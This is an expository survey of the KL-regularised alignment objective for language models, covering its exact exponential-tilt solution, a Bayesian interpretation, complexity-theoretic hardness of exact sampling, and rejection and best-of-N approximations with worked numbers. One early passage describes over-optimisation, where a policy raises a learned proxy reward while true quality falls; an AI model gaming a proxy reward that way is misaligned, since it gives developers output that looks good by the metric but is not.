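# Exact and approximate optimisation of the KL-regularised alignment objective for language models

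## What does the alignment objective ask for, and what is its exact solution?

Given a prompt x, a language model produces a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. Researchers write this distribution as π(y | x) and call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Alignment, in the narrow technical sense, means changing the policy so that the responses people want become more likely.

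Developers start from a model pretrained to imitate a large body of text, and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. This supervised fine-tuning produces the reference model, π_ref. Examples are limited by what people can write, and a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write the ideal one. The standard way to use such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to large pretrained language models.

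### From comparisons to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, drew four continuations of each text excerpt, and asked paid labellers to pick the best. They asked for choices because people in early trials struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Later work mostly uses pairs, and turns them into a numerical reward through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of noisy comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

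P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 per cent chance. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training maximises the probability that this formula assigns to the choices people made.

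*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the resulting pipeline in three phases: supervised fine-tuning, preference collection and reward modelling, and reinforcement learning against the learned reward. The last phase usually uses PPO, an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and nudges the policy towards the better ones. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) points out that training on verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, has the same objective but takes r from a source other than people.

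The learned score is a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, the quality it stands for. The human comparisons it is learned from are often inconsistent. When the OpenAI team checked its four-way comparisons, its members agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on sentiment and 46 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers also preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96 per cent of the time on the Reddit data, although the model was mostly copying whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. Over-optimisation occurs when optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. In the rest of this section, r is whatever reward the optimiser receives.

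Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to every reward for that prompt leaves the gaps between the rewards unchanged. Preference comparisons therefore cannot reveal this quantity, however many are collected, but leaving it undetermined is harmless.

### A penalty or a budget

Maximising expected reward alone is a bad objective even when the reward is perfect, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one response scores highest, the best policy puts all its probability on that response, because any probability placed elsewhere lowers the expected reward. Better exploration or a more accurate reward doesn't prevent this. In practice, the model loses fluency and starts repeating itself.

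The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Doubling the probability of one response adds log 2, about 0.69 nats, to the average for the share of the time the policy produces that response. If the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model rules out completely, the divergence is infinite. The KL-regularised objective is then

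J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts, where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π and β sets the price of departure. A small β means strong optimisation of the reward. Some papers put β in the opposite place: in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for instance, it multiplies the reward, so a large value there corresponds to a small one here.

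Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and within the range of the reward model's training data. The penalty was also part of the task, because they asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The same trade-off can be written with a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty: maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ. Ziegler and colleagues used this form in practice because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model. They set a target of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and used a controller that changed β by at most 2 per cent per step until the measured divergence matched the target.

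The two forms have the same solutions. Suppose π* maximises the penalised objective, and take any other policy that is no further from the reference model. If that policy earned more reward, it would also have the higher objective, since it pays no more in penalty, and that contradicts the choice of π*. *Advanced Policies* (2020) gives this argument for a closely related objective. Going the other way, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the budgeted problem has a unique solution of the same form as the penalised one, with Δ determining the strength of the tilt, which is 1/β in the notation here. (This needs a budget that actually binds. Once the policy can afford to produce nothing but top-scoring responses, extra budget is useless.)

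### The exact solution

For a fixed prompt, with no restriction on which distributions the policy may take, the maximiser of J is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

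One way to derive the formula is by calculus. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, attaches a Lagrange multiplier to the constraint that probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y | x) to zero. This gives log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating and normalising yields π*. Fan adds that the objective is strictly concave in π, so this stationary point is the only maximum.

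A second derivation is shorter and says more. Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Now substitute this into the objective. The reference probabilities in the reward cancel against those in the penalty, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique maximiser and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues give a version of this proof. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives another and states the condition that Z(x) be finite. Z(x) is always finite when rewards are bounded.

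The identity implies that the regret of any policy, meaning its shortfall from the best attainable value, is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). Maximising the objective is therefore equivalent to matching π*, provided the mismatch is measured in this direction, called reverse KL. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this equivalence, which it describes as probability matching.

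Yang and colleagues show that if a policy stays within the KL budget and comes within ε of the best expected reward possible under that budget, its reverse KL from the exact solution π* is at most ε/β. This bound is reassuring when β is large, but with β = 0.05, a reward shortfall of 0.1 guarantees only that the policy is within 2 nats of π*, so the two distributions could still be quite different.

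Preference data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant does not affect the exact solution. Adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), and Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that π* does not change. The scale of the reward does matter, because the formula depends on the reward only through the ratio r/β. Doubling all rewards therefore has the same effect as halving β.

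### Four responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, and β = 1. The reference model gives the responses probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the response with the highest reward is also the least likely.

Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, which sum to Z = 3.43. Dividing by Z gives π* = (0.146, 0.238, 0.323, 0.293). Mean reward rises from 0.75 under the reference model to 1.76 under π*, and the KL divergence of π* from the reference model is 0.53 nats. The objective is therefore 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23, which equals log Z, as expected.

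D is the best response but still not the most likely one under π*. The reference model makes D a third as likely as C, and a reward gap of 1 multiplies D's odds against C by only 2.7. When β = 1 and the rewards fit the Bradley-Terry model, the odds between two responses under π* are their odds under the reference model times the odds that people prefer one to the other. People prefer D to A by 20 to 1, and the reference model makes A 10 times as likely as D, so π* makes D twice as likely as A.

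Compare a policy that always answers D. It collects the maximum reward of 3 but pays −log 0.05, or 3.00 nats, so its objective is about 0.004. Leaving the reference model untouched scores 0.75. By the standard of this objective, always giving the best answer is worse than doing nothing, which may look perverse to anyone who fully trusts the reward. The remedy within the framework is a smaller β:

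| β | π* for A, B, C, D | Mean reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (π_ref) | 0.500, 0.300, 0.150, 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.307, 0.304, 0.251, 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.146, 0.238, 0.323, 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.016, 0.071, 0.264, 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 13.0 |

The last column holds the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of π*(y | x) to π_ref(y | x) over all responses. At β = 1, D has the largest ratio, 0.293/0.05 = 5.9. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that π* produces, while the coverage coefficient takes the maximum, so it reflects how rare the wanted responses are under the reference model. As β approaches zero, the coefficient in this example approaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the reference model gave D a probability of one in a million, the limit would be a million,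 and it would take a million samples from the reference model, on average, to find D.

### The reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues argue that it should be understood this way. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which is the reference model updated on the assumption that its output is good.

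They make this literal with a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that a response is acceptable. If all rewards are zero or negative and β = 1, exp(r(x, y)) can serve as the probability that O = 1 given y. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then π* is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random sample from the reference model is inoffensive. In the four-response example, subtracting 3 from each makes all the rewards zero or negative without changing π*. The acceptance probabilities become 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and Z becomes 0.17, which is one over the coverage coefficient.

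Training has a place in this picture as well. Jensen's inequality, which bounds the logarithm of an average from below by the average of the logarithms, gives

log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for any policy π. The right-hand side is the alignment objective. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound, and they call raising it by adjusting π variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. The gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*), the regret again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for agents, where a whole trajectory of states takes the place of a single response, and notes that it was already known in research on control as inference.

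Korbak and colleagues think this is more than a change of vocabulary, and cite what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without the KL term makes language models degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the divergence explains the difference. That is a reasonable inference about the source of the fluency, but it doesn't show that exp(r/β) is the right evidence. Because exp(r/β) is computed from a learned reward and a hand-picked β, it is not the probability of anything observed, and Fan more cautiously calls it a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings.

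They also say they could not explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, reward had grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The exact solution may explain at least part of this. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then π* raises the mean reward by s²/β, and its KL divergence from the reference model is s²/(2β²) nats. The gain is therefore s times the square root of twice the KL divergence. This explanation may not hold for policies in the middle of training, which are not exact solutions.

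The Bayesian reading is useful mainly because it separates defining a target distribution, by choosing π_ref, r and β, from getting a model to match it. Either step can fail, so a model may behave badly because it matches a bad target or because it fails to match a good one.

### Three things "exact" can mean

Papers on alignment use the word "exact" for achievements of very different difficulty.

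The formula for π* fits on one line and has some practical use. The reference model and the reward model are enough to compute the odds of one given response against another under π*, because Z cancels. The probability of a single response requires Z, which is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues say that Z takes a lot of computation to estimate, which makes the formula hard to use. Its rearranged form is still the starting point of their method, DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Zhao treats the theorem as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective, and warns against reading it as an instruction to enumerate responses.

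An **exact sampler** is a procedure whose outputs follow the distribution π*. With four responses, a table of their probabilities and a random number are enough. For a real model, exact sampling is a computational problem, but it doesn't have to involve training, since one can instead change how responses are drawn from the reference model. Estimating an average under π* is less demanding than sampling from it. Ziegler and colleagues made such an estimate in 2019 by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). The estimate showed that their PPO-trained policy fell well short of the optimum until they trained it for longer.

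**An exact gradient.** A real policy is a neural network with a fixed number of parameters, and π* may lie outside the set of distributions it can represent. The assumption that π* lies inside this set is called realisability. Without it, training can at best find the best policy the network can represent, and "exact" means following the true gradient of J with respect to the parameters. Ji and colleagues use "exact" in this sense in their title. They prove that, for any parametrisation, the gradient of their loss, computed on K sampled responses per prompt, points in the same direction as the gradient of J as K goes to infinity. Training may still not reach π*, or even the best policy the network can represent, because gradient ascent on a neural network can stall.

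The four-response example shows how a restricted policy class can keep a model from reaching the optimum. Suppose the model cannot distinguish C from D, so C always stays three times as likely as D. At β = 1, the best policy it can reach is (0.156, 0.254, 0.443, 0.148). This policy has an objective of 1.167, compared with the optimum of 1.232, so its regret is 0.065. The true gradient is zero at this point, so more training would not change the policy.

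The direction of the KL also matters in this restricted class. Minimising the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), gives π* when the class contains it. Here it gives (0.146, 0.238, 0.462, 0.154), which matches π* exactly on A and B but does slightly worse on the objective, with a regret of 0.066. The difference is small in this mildly restricted class, but Ji and colleagues argue that for language models it is large enough to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

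## Why can the exact solution not simply be computed?

Computing Z(x) from its definition means scoring every response the reference model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible responses of 30 tokens, a length of only a sentence or two. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simpler quantity, the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". A language model directly gives the probability of "love" after any one beginning, but the overall probability is a sum over all possible beginnings, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

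Ordinary generation avoids such sums by picking one token at a time. π* has next-token probabilities too, as every distribution over sequences does. They come from adding up π* over all responses that share a beginning:

π*(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) × V(y_≤t) / V(y_<t).

Here y_<t is the tokens so far, and y_≤t is those tokens plus the candidate y_t. The value function V is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of the partial response. For an empty response, it equals Z(x). Each value of V is an average over all continuations, so computing the solution token by token replaces one enormous sum with many.

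Suppose that in the four-response example, A and B start with one token, and C and D start with another. The reference model picks the C-D token with probability 0.20. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 10.56 over responses that start with that token and 3.43 over all responses. π* therefore picks the token with probability 0.20 × 10.56/3.43 = 0.62, about three times the reference probability, purely because of what can come after it.

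Adjusting each next-token distribution separately does not generally produce π*. Take β = 1 and let the reward be the log probability of the response under the reference model, so that π* is proportional to the square of π_ref. Squaring each next-token distribution and renormalising, which amounts to lowering the sampling temperature, gives a different result. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or "b" with probability 0.4, followed by a single ending. Squaring token by token gives "a" a probability of 0.69, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives it 0.18, because its probability is spread over ten endings. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes the same difference between local and global reweighting, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* proves that the sequence-level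 version favours tokens with more predictable continuations.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, measured how badly a local shortcut can do. They wanted 30-token texts containing "amazing" from Gemma-2B, a small open model. The exact target is the model's own distribution restricted to such texts. The shortcut let the model run freely and forced in "amazing" as token 30 if it had not appeared by token 29. The forward KL from the target to this sampler was 6.06 nats. Only 0.23 per cent of the model's ordinary texts contain the string, so the forward KL from the target to the unmodified model is −log 0.0023, or about 6.07 nats. The shortcut always met the constraint but was almost as far from the target as the unmodified model. When they instead trained a model towards the target and filtered out failing outputs, the forward KL was 0.63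 nats.

A shortcut might still exist, since sums with exponentially many terms sometimes simplify to short calculations. Complexity theory gives reason to expect no general shortcut.

### A logic puzzle inside the partition function

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked efficiently given a solution. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true-or-false values to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and hardly anyone expects such an algorithm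 to exist. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments make the formula true. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because one exists exactly when the count is above zero.

To prove a task hard, one shows that a solver for it could be put to work on SAT. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, do this with a construction short enough to follow in full. Take the formula

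(v₁ or not v₂ or v₃) and (not v₁ or not v₃).

1. Build a reference model whose first three tokens are random bits, one for each variable. Each of the eight assignments then has probability 1/8.
2. Let the model check the assignment it has just generated. If the formula is true, the model ends the response at position 4. If not, it outputs one of two filler tokens at random and ends the response at position 5. Checking is quick, so every next-token probability is easy to compute.
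3. Work out the total probability of responses that end at position 4. Five of the eight assignments make the formula true, so it is 5/8. With m variables it is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m.

An algorithm that computed that probability exactly for every such model could also count the solutions of any formula. The computation is therefore #P-hard, even for a condition as simple as "ends at position 4".

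The two filler tokens split the probability of each failing assignment in half, so if the formula has a solution, the most likely response contains one. Finding the most likely response is therefore NP-hard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this problem to alignment by setting the reward to the log probability under the reference model, so that π* concentrates on the most likely response as β approaches zero.

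Pachet and Roy write about conditioning on a constraint, but their construction also works for ordinary finite rewards. Suppose β = 1 and the reward is 1 for responses that end at position 4 and 0 for all others. Then Z = 1 + (e − 1) × 5/8 ≈ 2.07, and we can solve this equation for the count if we know Z exactly. Computing Z is therefore #P-hard even for a reward that takes two values and depends only on length.

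Sampling from π* is nevertheless easy here. No response's weight exp(r/β) is more than e times another's, so rejection sampling, which draws from the reference model and discards some of the draws, produces an exact sample after fewer than three draws on average, without computing Z. Pachet and Roy's conclusion that exact sampling requires #P-hard quantities holds for a sampler that computes exact next-token probabilities from left to right, but not for every sampler.

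Approximate sampling is NP-hard as well if 1/β may grow in proportion to the length of the response. For a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, β = 1/75 makes the solution's weight exp(75). This is about 300 times the combined weight of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ failures, so π* gives the solution a probability of 99.7 per cent. A sampler even roughly close to π* would therefore find the solution most of the time. The coverage coefficient reflects the change, rising from below 3 at β = 1 to about 10³⁰ at β = 1/75. Such a small β is less unusual than it looks, since a reward gap of 4 with β = 0.05 has a slightly stronger effect.

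Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that finding even one valid string can be NP-hard, even when the generator gives every string a positive probability. They also describe an obstacle that does not depend on whether P equals NP. Their generator produces D − 1 random bits and then a last bit that makes the total number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence, where it makes the total even. The task is to output an even string that the generator could produce. Querying the generator on any other sequence only rules out that sequence, so an algorithm needs on the order of 2^(D−1) queries. Botta and colleagues think something similar could happen in practice, since language models often behave unpredictably on rare, long strings.

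### What no efficient model can represent

Doing an enormous amount of computation once during training and storing the results in the weights does not, in general, make the exact solution fast to compute at generation time. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows this for autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right using next-token probabilities. The result holds even with unlimited training data and training computation, provided that the number of parameters and the running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text. It assumes that SAT has no efficient solution even with the help of a polynomial amount of stored advice (NP ⊄ P/poly), which is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP and also widely believed.

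Their counterexample is a distribution over texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that makes it true. The probability of a complete text is easy to compute up to a constant, by checking the assignment and the text's length, but the probability of the first token after the formula is hard to compute. For any formula φ, we can add a new first variable u and form "not u, or φ". Setting u to false always makes this new formula true, so the distribution contains texts that begin with it. Setting u to true works only if φ has a solution. The probability that the next token is 1, meaning u is true, is therefore above zero exactly when φ is satisfiable, so a model with the right next-token probabilities could be used to decide satisfiability in one step.

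Kim and colleagues study a case closer to alignment. Their reference model can generate any formula followed by any assignment, and a filter removes the texts in which the assignment doesn't satisfy the formula. The result is π* for a reward of zero on texts that pass and minus infinity on texts that fail. They prove that if P ≠ NP, no efficient autoregressive model has this distribution. Such a model could be used to check efficiently whether a formula has a solution, because the formula has a positive probability as the beginning of a text exactly when some assignment satisfies it.

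This proof relies on distinguishing zero from non-zero probabilities, which makes it weaker for the usual objective, because with finite rewards π* gives positive probability to every response the reference model can produce. Lin and colleagues partly address this by constructing a distribution that gives every string positive probability. They show that no efficient model can compute its next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even using randomness. But they require the approximation to hold after every prefix, including very unlikely ones, so a model could fail that test and still be close to the target on average.

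*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that, if one-way functions exist, there is a distribution that an ordinary program can sample efficiently but that no efficient autoregressive model can approximate closely, even on average. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Any such model's excess prediction loss on this distribution grows at least linearly with length. The excess loss is the forward KL from the distribution to the model, so here the error occurs on typical text.

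A distribution can be easy to sample and still be too hard for any left-to-right model to generate. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from earlier work, a number followed by its prime factors. A program can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a left-to-right model must write the number first and then factor it. Alignment can lead to such a target even when the reference model only produces random digits and the reward only checks that the factors are prime and multiply to the number. Arnon and colleagues prove that a model free to insert text anywhere can handle cases like this by generating the factors and then putting their product in front.

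Another workaround that Lin and colleagues describe is to let the model generate text that isn't part of the response, as models that reason before answering do. Such a model could choose the primes while reasoning and then state the product and the factors in the required order, so the limits on representation don't apply directly to its final answers. Reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty when the prompt itself contains the hard problem, because a polynomial amount of reasoning is still a polynomial amount of computation. Under the usual assumptions, that isn't enough to solve every SAT formula a user might type in.

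### How much this says about real rewards

The results that rest on NP or #P are all worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works for every reference model and every reward, and their proofs use models and rewards built to encode puzzles. A reward model that scores helpfulness is a different sort of function, and nobody has shown that its π* is hard to sample from. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most efficiently checkable languages cause the problem they found, or only a few specially built ones.

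Pachet and Roy suggest that their hardness results explain why language models miss by one syllable when a user requests a line of exactly twelve. The results do not seem sufficient to explain this, because they describe how computation time grows with text length, and a twelve-syllable line is short enough for many methods that would be impractical on long texts.

The worry is more serious for verifiable rewards. Checking a formal proof or running a program's tests is easy, but finding the proof or the program can be very hard, the same asymmetry that defines NP. With a small enough β, an exact sampler for π* would find a valid proof whenever the reference model gave one nonzero probability, so a sampler that is both general and efficient is unlikely to exist.

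### Cases that are easy

When there are only a few candidate responses, as in the four-response example, the exact solution can be computed directly from the formula. Requiring a response to begin with particular words is also easy, because the model can continue from them.

Exact sampling with a pass/fail reward is easy when the reference model often passes. If failing responses get a reward of minus infinity, Z is the pass rate, and one exact sample takes 1/Z draws on average. A pass rate of one half means two draws. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose constraints that the model rarely met. The pass rate for "amazing" was 0.23 per cent, which means about 435 draws, and the rate for giving stories with a gloomy opening a happy ending was 0.5 per cent, which means 200 draws.

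Knowing which partial responses can still succeed makes it much easier to find a valid response, but helps less with matching π*. Botta and colleagues consider a model that outputs D random bits when only the all-zero string is valid. Drawing whole strings until one passes takes D × 2^D token draws on average. Using a perfect checker of partial strings to reject each bad token immediately cuts this to 2D. For D = 20, that is 40 draws instead of 21 million. If instead every three-bit string except 111 is valid, the exact solution gives each of the seven valid strings a probability of 1/7, but rejecting bad tokens one at a time gives 110 a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/8. The checker shows only whether a valid ending exists, while computing π* requires the total probability of the valid endings.

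The most instructive easy case is a Markov model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with a reward that is a sum over neighbouring pairs of tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* gives the exact solution. Let P(a, b) be the reference probability of going from token a to token b and r(a, b) the reward for that step, and define

G(a, b) = P(a, b) exp(r(a, b)/β).

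Set h_m(a) = 1 for every token at the final position m, and work backwards:

h_t(a) = Σ_b G(a, b) h_{t+1}(b).

Here h is the value function for the remaining rewards. Under the exact solution, the probability of moving from a at position t − 1 to b at position t is G(a, b) h_t(b) / h_{t−1}(a).

Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, the reference model picks each with probability 1/2, and β = 1. Each b that follows another b earns a reward of log 3, and nothing else is rewarded. On the last step, the exact solution moves from a to b with probability 0.50, just as the reference model does. The probability is 0.67 with two steps left and 0.70 with three, and it settles near 0.71 far from the end, because reaching b early leaves time to collect rewards there. With 1,000 tokens and 500 steps, the recursion that computes these probabilities needs about 500 million multiplications, while direct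 enumeration would involve more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences.

The recursion works because the future depends on the past only through the last token. According to Pachet and Roy, the tractability of exact conditioning depends on whether a small state can summarise both the model and the constraint. A model that conditions on the previous two tokens is a Markov model over pairs, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion pairs, and a transformer's predictions can depend on thousands of earlier tokens. The recursion also needs a reward that splits into terms over neighbouring tokens. A penalty for immediate repetition does, but a reward model's score for a whole answer generally doesn't.

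For diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, the difficulty of sampling from the exact solution depends on the form of the reward. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, study this solution with a diffusion model as the reference. They give an efficient approximate sampler for linear rewards and another for rewards that increase with the square of a single linear measurement of the output. If the reward decreases with that square, even approximate sampling is NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of integers into two groups with equal sums. Because it uses exponentially large coefficients, efficient sampling might still be possible with moderate ones, though they doubt it.

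Tractability also depends on the choice of penalty. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which penalises how far each sample has to move. The squared-penalty reward that was hard under KL then becomes tractable, along with other concave rewards, because the task reduces to moving each sample to a nearby point with a better reward. However, the solution differs from π* because it shifts the outputs themselves, whereas the KL solution changes only how often each one appears.

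## How close can sampling whole responses come, and at what cost?

The hardness results rule out a general shortcut, but a developer with one prompt and one reward model may not need one. The simplest approach is to generate complete responses from the reference model, score them, and decide which to return, without changing the model's weights. Methods of this kind don't require the value of Z. They differ in how fast the number of responses they require grows as β shrinks, and not all of them approach π*.

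### Rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. Rejection sampling repeats two steps until it accepts something:

1. Draw a response y from π_ref.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β).

The probability that a round draws and accepts a particular y is π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by the constant exp(r_max/β). This is proportional to π*(y | x), so the accepted response is an exact sample from π*. A round succeeds with probability Z/exp(r_max/β), so the expected number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is the coverage coefficient. In the four-response example, it is 5.9 draws at β = 1 and 13.0 at β = 0.5.

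The expected number of draws can never exceed exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, but it can come close if nearly all of the reference model's responses are bad. For R = 5, this limit is about 22,000 draws at β = 0.5 and an impractical 5 × 10²¹ or so at β = 0.1. Typical prompts should need fewer draws, because mediocre responses also add to Z. If the rewards are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the best response lies 4 above the mean, the expected number at β = 0.5 is about 400.

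A more awkward problem is that nobody knows r_max for a learned reward model. Guessing too high keeps the sample exact but requires more draws. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 1 multiplies the number of draws by 22,000. If the guess is too low, the sampler accepts every response with a reward above it with probability 1, so the best responses appear too rarely and the sample is no longer exact.

### Soft best-of-N

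Soft best-of-N avoids r_max and fixes the cost in advance. It draws N responses from π_ref and returns one of them, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Statisticians know this as importance resampling. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that its output distribution π_N satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_N) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N),

where CV² is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by Z². The bound falls roughly as 1/N. In the four-response example at β = 1, CV² is 1.64, so 16 drafts give a gap of at most 0.098 nats.

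This is a bound on the forward KL, while regret depends on the reverse KL. Both can be calculated exactly in the example, and at N = 16 each is about 0.009 nats, a tenth of the bound. Verdun and colleagues argue that the 1/N rate cannot be improved in general. For a fixed prompt and β, however, the gap eventually shrinks as 1/N², because resampling gives each response a probability with a relative error of order 1/N, and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of that error. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, find the same 1/N² rate when they use resampling to combine several similar policies.

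Faster convergence at large N doesn't help much when β is small, because it starts only once N is enormous. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues guarantee a forward KL of at most ε whenever β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4Nε). With ε = 0.1, a thousand drafts are enough for β = 0.17. Halving β to 0.083 raises the number of drafts the guarantee requires to about 400,000.

A smaller model can write the drafts using less compute than the reference model, if the weight of each draft is multiplied by π_ref(y | x)/π_small(y | x) to correct for the difference between the two models. The small model must give some probability to everything the reference model can produce. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) relaxes this requirement by pooling drafts from several small models, so that only one of them has to give some probability to each response. The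 paper applies the method to one reasoning step at a time. Its guarantee contains a factor of exp(2R/β), and its experiments use β = 0.05. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that factor is e⁴⁰, so the bound is useless at any practical number of drafts, although the method may still work well.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It is older and more popular than the soft version, and it has no β. It uses only the ranking of the rewards, so doubling every reward changes π* but not best-of-N.

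Its distance from the reference model is easy to work out when there are no ties and no single response has much probability. Rank responses by the fraction u of the reference model's output that scores lower. For one random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL(best-of-N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

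The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 3.86 nats at N = 128. Many papers treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper assumes that all rewards for a prompt are distinct and that the number of possible responses is finite. In its counterexample, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the good answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

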